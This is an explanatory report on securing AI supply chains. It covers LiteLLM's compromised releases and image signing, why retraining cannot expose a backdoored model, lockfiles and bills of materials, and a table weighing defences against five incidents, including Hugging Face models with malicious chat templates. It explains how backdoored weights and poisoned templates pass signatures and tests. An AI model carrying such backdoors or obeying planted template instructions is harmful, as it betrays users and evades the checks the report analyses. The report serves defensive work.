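After the March attack, LiteLLM started signing its container images, beginning with version 1.83.0. It signed them using the free tool cosign and a single stored private key. The pipeline had access to that key, so anyone who controlled the pipeline could sign with it.

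LiteLLM replaced the signing key on 23 October, two days after the malicious release. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* tells customers to trust the old key's signatures only on images published before that release. Customers therefore need to know when an image was published as well as who signed it.

On 15 November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, which a thief could have copied and used elsewhere months later. Each release now gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service. The certificate identifies the pipeline that made the release, and a public log called Rekor records the signature.

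The new method would probably not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker changed LiteLLM's own pipeline and ran it, and Sigstore would have issued that run a certificate as usual. The public log would have helped investigators afterwards, because the attacker deleted LiteLLM's records of the release but could not have deleted an entry from a log that LiteLLM does not run.

Customers also have to set up a check before these signatures protect them. Amazon's cloud does not check cosign signatures when it starts a container, and Google's Binary Authorization service cannot check the new kind, so LiteLLM describes other ways to add the check. It also tells customers to require the exact name of its pipeline, because a looser rule could accept a signature from a different pipeline.

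Provenance and signing are less developed for model files than for container images. A 2023 study of Hugging Face, cited by Cesarano and Monperrus, found that provenance information for models was widely incomplete and that publishers rarely signed it. Someone who downloaded a typical model from the hub at that time had no signature to check.

### Why nobody can repeat a training run exactly

Reproducible builds let an outsider check software without trusting whoever signed it, by repeating the build and comparing checksums. This would have exposed the SolarWinds attack if an outsider had been able to rebuild Orion from its clean source. Even a rough comparison can help. In 2024, developers raised the alarm about Ultralytics after noticing a discrepancy in the package on PyPI, and developers of other projects separately found the cryptocurrency miner running in their own applications (Nguyen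 et al.).

The comparison fails for trained models because of the way computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Then

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

Real machines keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. The chips used for training divide each large sum among many small processors, and the order in which they combine the results can vary from run to run. The training software may also use different methods for the same calculation. These differences grow over millions of steps, so two runs that nobody has tampered with end with different weights, even on the same machines.

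Let *M* be the event that a repeated run fails to match the published file. For reproducible software, *M* almost never happens if the supplier is honest and almost always happens if someone has tampered with the build. For training,

P(*M* | honest) ≈ P(*M* | tampered) ≈ 1.

An intruder in a training cluster could produce a backdoored model with a valid attestation. Nobody could expose the tampering by training the model again, even with the same data and enough computing power, because a mismatch between the original and retrained models would not be evidence of tampering.

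NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of a guide that Australia issued with seven allied agencies, recommends reproducible builds for models. Developers would release a model's components with instructions, and users would assemble the model and compare its checksum. This can work for packaging a model or converting its format, but not for ordinary training.

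Cesarano and Monperrus propose separating training, which nobody can repeat, from the steps that anyone can repeat. An outsider could check data preparation and the later quantization and packaging by repeating them, so only training would need other evidence. These checks would reveal a file swapped between two steps, but not the quantization attack described earlier, because in that attack the quantization is done correctly.

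One way to check the training step is to measure how much honest runs normally differ and test whether a new run falls within that range. A backdoored model could pass this test for the same reason it passes tests on clean data.

The other option is hardware attestation. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying it. This could show that a supplier used the training code it described, and also the dataset it described if the statement covered the data. It would not show that the dataset was free of poison, and the buyer would still have to trust the chip's maker. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, neither option yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

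### Four gaps and 11,508 packages

Cesarano and Monperrus call the problem of checking trained models the verifiability gap. They also describe gaps in versioning, observability and traceability. All four gaps make it harder to respond to an attack, although only some of the examples given involve an attacker.

Ordinary software projects rebuild a working combination of packages from a lockfile, which lists the exact version of each one. AI systems also depend on combinations that no lockfile records. The retailer's assistant may search its documents with an index, which works only with the model that converted the documents into numbers. If an engineer updates that model without rebuilding the index, the assistant keeps running but retrieves the wrong passages. An adapter also needs the exact base model that its author trained it on.

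The proposed remedy is a lockfile for the whole system, including models, prompts, indexes and adapters, with software that rejects incompatible combinations. After an attack, the retailer could then return to the last combination it trusted. A rented model is harder to include because its provider controls the version. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. They suggest contracts that commit a provider to a fixed version, with cryptographic evidence of what it is serving.

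The observability gap exists because AI systems often fail without producing an error. Suppose the retailer rebuilds its index, tightens a filter and edits the assistant's instructions within two weeks, and the answers get worse. The servers still respond quickly, so the usual monitoring shows nothing wrong, and nobody can tell which change was responsible. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend labelling every answer with the version of each component that produced it, then watching for unusual shifts in the answers. A backdoor that affects ten conversations in a million would probably not cause a noticeable shift. But once someone had identified the bad component, the retailer could use the labels to find every answer it might have affected.

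Traceability means being able to find everything that went into a model and everything that people later made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software tracked which models those were, so nobody could produce a complete list. If an attacker poisoned a dataset, its users would have the same difficulty identifying the affected models.

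The allied guidance tells organisations to require and maintain AI bills of materials, though it describes them as still emerging. Cesarano and Monperrus add that each one documents a single model or dataset and does not connect it to its ancestors and descendants. They propose signed statements of ancestry that reveal as little else as possible. Suppliers have reasons to refuse even these, since the data may be under a confidential licence, the training method may be a trade secret, and disclosure may expose them to lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore expect that contracts or regulation will have to compel some disclosure.

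Their measurements show how long a full inventory would be. They used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each job in an AI system, kept those whose real-world use they could confirm, and traced the packages each one needed. The 48 chosen projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on add 309 million, nearly four times as many.

The total of 11,508 packages is an undercount for those projects because it leaves out indirect dependencies of the C and C++ code. It also leaves out connections that appear only when the software runs. About 62% of the code in the chosen projects belongs to shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring tools, so an inventory limited to obviously AI-related components would omit most of the code.

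### Measures that assume something is bad

The checks above are meant to keep bad assets out. Other measures limit the damage when one gets in, or delay a customer's use of new releases until others have examined them.

Pinning a package to a fixed version stops an installer from fetching new releases automatically. A version label alone may not be enough, because it can be redirected, as Trivy's tags were. In October, the LiteLLM container labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to the malicious image for more than two hours. Customers who had specified an image by its digest, a checksum of the whole image, kept the one they had.

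Pinning also preserves any flaws in the pinned version, and it can be unclear whether pinning would have stopped a particular attack. 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць*, a Ukrainian news report, attributes the March theft to LiteLLM's pipeline downloading the altered Trivy scanner without checking its digital identifier. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* disputes one explanation of how that happened, because all the installation logs it sampled from 19 to 24 March show a clean version of Trivy arriving through the package source that LiteLLM used. Boost Security also found that LiteLLM did not use the GitHub component whose labels the attackers had redirected. Without knowing how the altered scanner reached LiteLLM, nobody can say whether pinning Trivy would have prevented the theft.

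Using a model format without code, such as safetensors, is one of the easiest measures to adopt because, according to the allied guidance, such formats rarely have significant disadvantages.

Isolation means running a component with access to little else. The allied guidance recommends testing outside data on separate machines before moving it into an organisation's own systems. Suppliers need isolation as much as their customers do. LiteLLM's security scanner did not need access to its publishing tokens, and the agent platform that the attacker entered in October did not need full control of every repository. Giving that platform a narrower token would have forced the attacker to find another way in.

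Some secrets are harder to isolate. A LiteLLM proxy needs the AI companies' keys to work, so malware inside the proxy may reach those keys no matter how carefully the retailer has separated it from other systems. The retailer can still limit what each key allows and how much anyone can spend with it.

Replacing a stolen key makes it useless to the attacker. In October, a customer infected in the first minutes would have had nearly three hours to do this between PyPI's quarantine and the attacker's first tests of stolen logins, if the timing was typical and the customer heard the news at once. Many organisations are far slower. According to 24 Канал, Kevin Beaumont told reporters that some keys stolen in March still worked almost five months later, although affected organisations had publicly said they had replaced them all.

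The table applies these measures to five incidents. The first is a group of about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that researchers disclosed in February 2024. "Stopped" means the measure would have prevented the harm if people had used it properly.

| Incident | Signature or attestation | Fixed version or a week's delay | Model format without code | Isolation and few permissions | Prompt revocation of keys |
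|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face models that ran code on loading, 2024 | Missed: an attacker can sign its own upload | Mostly missed: the first version was already malicious | Stopped: loading would have run no code | Limited: the code could reach only the isolated machine | Limited: stolen keys would soon have stopped working |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | An attestation would have stopped it, but LiteLLM did not yet provide them | Stopped: PyPI removed the files within hours | No effect: this was a software package | Stopped if the scanner could not read publishing tokens; otherwise limited | Limited for customers; full revocation at Trivy might have prevented it |
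| Mistral package, May 2026 | Stopped if the worm had only a token; missed if it controlled the pipeline | A fixed older version stopped it; a delay worked if removal came in time | No effect | Limited: the malware could take only the secrets within its reach | Limited: a worm can use a token within seconds |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The signature missed it; an exact check of the source name would have stopped it | Stopped: the malicious files were online for less than three hours | No effect | A narrow token might have prevented it; otherwise limited | Cancelling the leaked master key would have closed the attacker's route |
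| Hugging Face models with malicious templates, November 2026 | Missed: the attackers owned the accounts | A fixed copy from before the template change avoided the trap; a later one did not | Missed: the instructions were ordinary text | Stopped for an agent that could not run commands; limited for people who ran them | Limited: useful only after a theft |

Pinning and delay work best against corrupted updates to software that people already use. They do little against a new upload that was malicious from the start, where the file format and the agent's permissions matter more. None of the five incidents involved poisoned weights. Most of these measures would fail against a backdoored refund assistant, though a limit on refunds would cap the loss. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in developers' discussions, where concrete solutions to problems with models and data were scarce.

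### When waiting is dangerous

TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies spotted the October release within six minutes, so even a one-day delay would have been enough. That delay would have been useless against the SolarWinds attack, which went undetected for months. Attackers who expect customers to wait a week could also keep their malware dormant for longer.

Customers who wait to update go without security fixes in the meantime. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes a warning from researchers at the security firm Check Point about two critical flaws. One let a user with read-only access take over the proxy. The other let any user redirect the proxy's requests to their own server and capture the AI companies' API keys. Version 1.83.9 fixed both, and the advice was to install it immediately.

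Pinning a version can avoid one danger but leave another in place, as happened with a third flaw. According to LiteLLM, the way its proxy checked keys in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 let an attacker insert commands into its database queries. A retailer that had pinned its version just below 1.82.7, the first malicious release of March, avoided the malware but kept this flaw until it updated.

A rough calculation shows when to wait. Suppose a malicious release and an unrepaired flaw would do equal harm. Let *m* be the chance that a release is malicious, *c* the chance that someone exposes it during the delay, and *f* the chance that attackers exploit a flaw during the delay that the release would have fixed. Waiting is better if

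*m* × *c* > *f*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 release in 1,000 is malicious and someone exposes 90% of those within a week. The chance that waiting a week saves a customer from a malicious release is then 0.0009. If 1 release in 50 fixes a serious flaw and attackers would reach 1 in 100 unprotected customers that week, the chance that waiting lets an attacker in through an unfixed flaw, *f*, is 0.0002, so waiting is better. If the customer already knows that this release fixes a serious flaw, and attackers are reaching 1 in 20 customers a week, *f* rises to 0.05 and the customer should update immediately.

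This supports waiting to install new releases, except for urgent repairs, as PyPI advises. But the exception gives attackers a reason to present a malicious release as an urgent repair. Before making an exception, a customer should look for an independent notice of the flaw.

LiteLLM argues that AI has made it more dangerous to delay installing security fixes, because attackers can use AI agents to work out a flaw from the public fix before customers have installed it. It plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry first and publish them later. This would protect organisations that use the registry. Until the fixes are published, everyone else would remain exposed without knowing it, and fewer outsiders could check the private release for malware.

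### Who is responsible for checking

The Australian and allied guidance puts much of the work on the organisation that adopts an AI system. It provides questions to ask suppliers, such as how they know that nobody has tampered with their training data. It also recommends a contract that sets out each side's duties, and suggests including a right to audit the supplier and a requirement that the supplier report incidents. A government department or a large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a small retailer that downloads a free model has no contract to add them to.

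The guidance is not legally binding, and its two editions differ on how common AI data poisoning is. The Australian edition cites research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims, while the allied edition mentions only "several organisations". The vaguer wording is safer because poisoning is very hard to detect, so an organisation may not know whether it has been a victim, and neither edition explains how the research established that the attacks had happened.

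The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or the pretrained components used in training (Article 15). High-risk uses include deciding whether people can get credit, so the requirement would apply to the dishonestly trained loan model in the earlier example, but probably not to a refund assistant. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until, at the latest, December 2027 for those systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

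The Act does not specify how a company should show that a borrowed model is free of backdoors, and no available test can show this. A company can document where the model came from, which tests it ran and what it did to limit the damage a backdoor could do. These records are useful evidence of care, but an honest company could do all of this and still have a backdoored model.

Platforms and users disagree about who should examine free downloads. LM Studio left users to check chat templates, and users do know best what permissions their agents have and how much harm a wrong answer could do. But a platform can check a file once and spare thousands of users from repeating the work. The work involved is not a convincing reason to leave simple checks to users, since Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face from outside the company.

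A platform can look for hidden programs and altered templates, and stop strangers from taking over abandoned account names. It cannot certify that a model's weights are safe, though users might take a clean scan to mean that they are. Users would still have to decide what a model may do once it is running.

Paying customers currently get some protection that others do not. The October attack did not affect businesses that used LiteLLM's private enterprise release, but people who installed the free public version while it was compromised received the malware.
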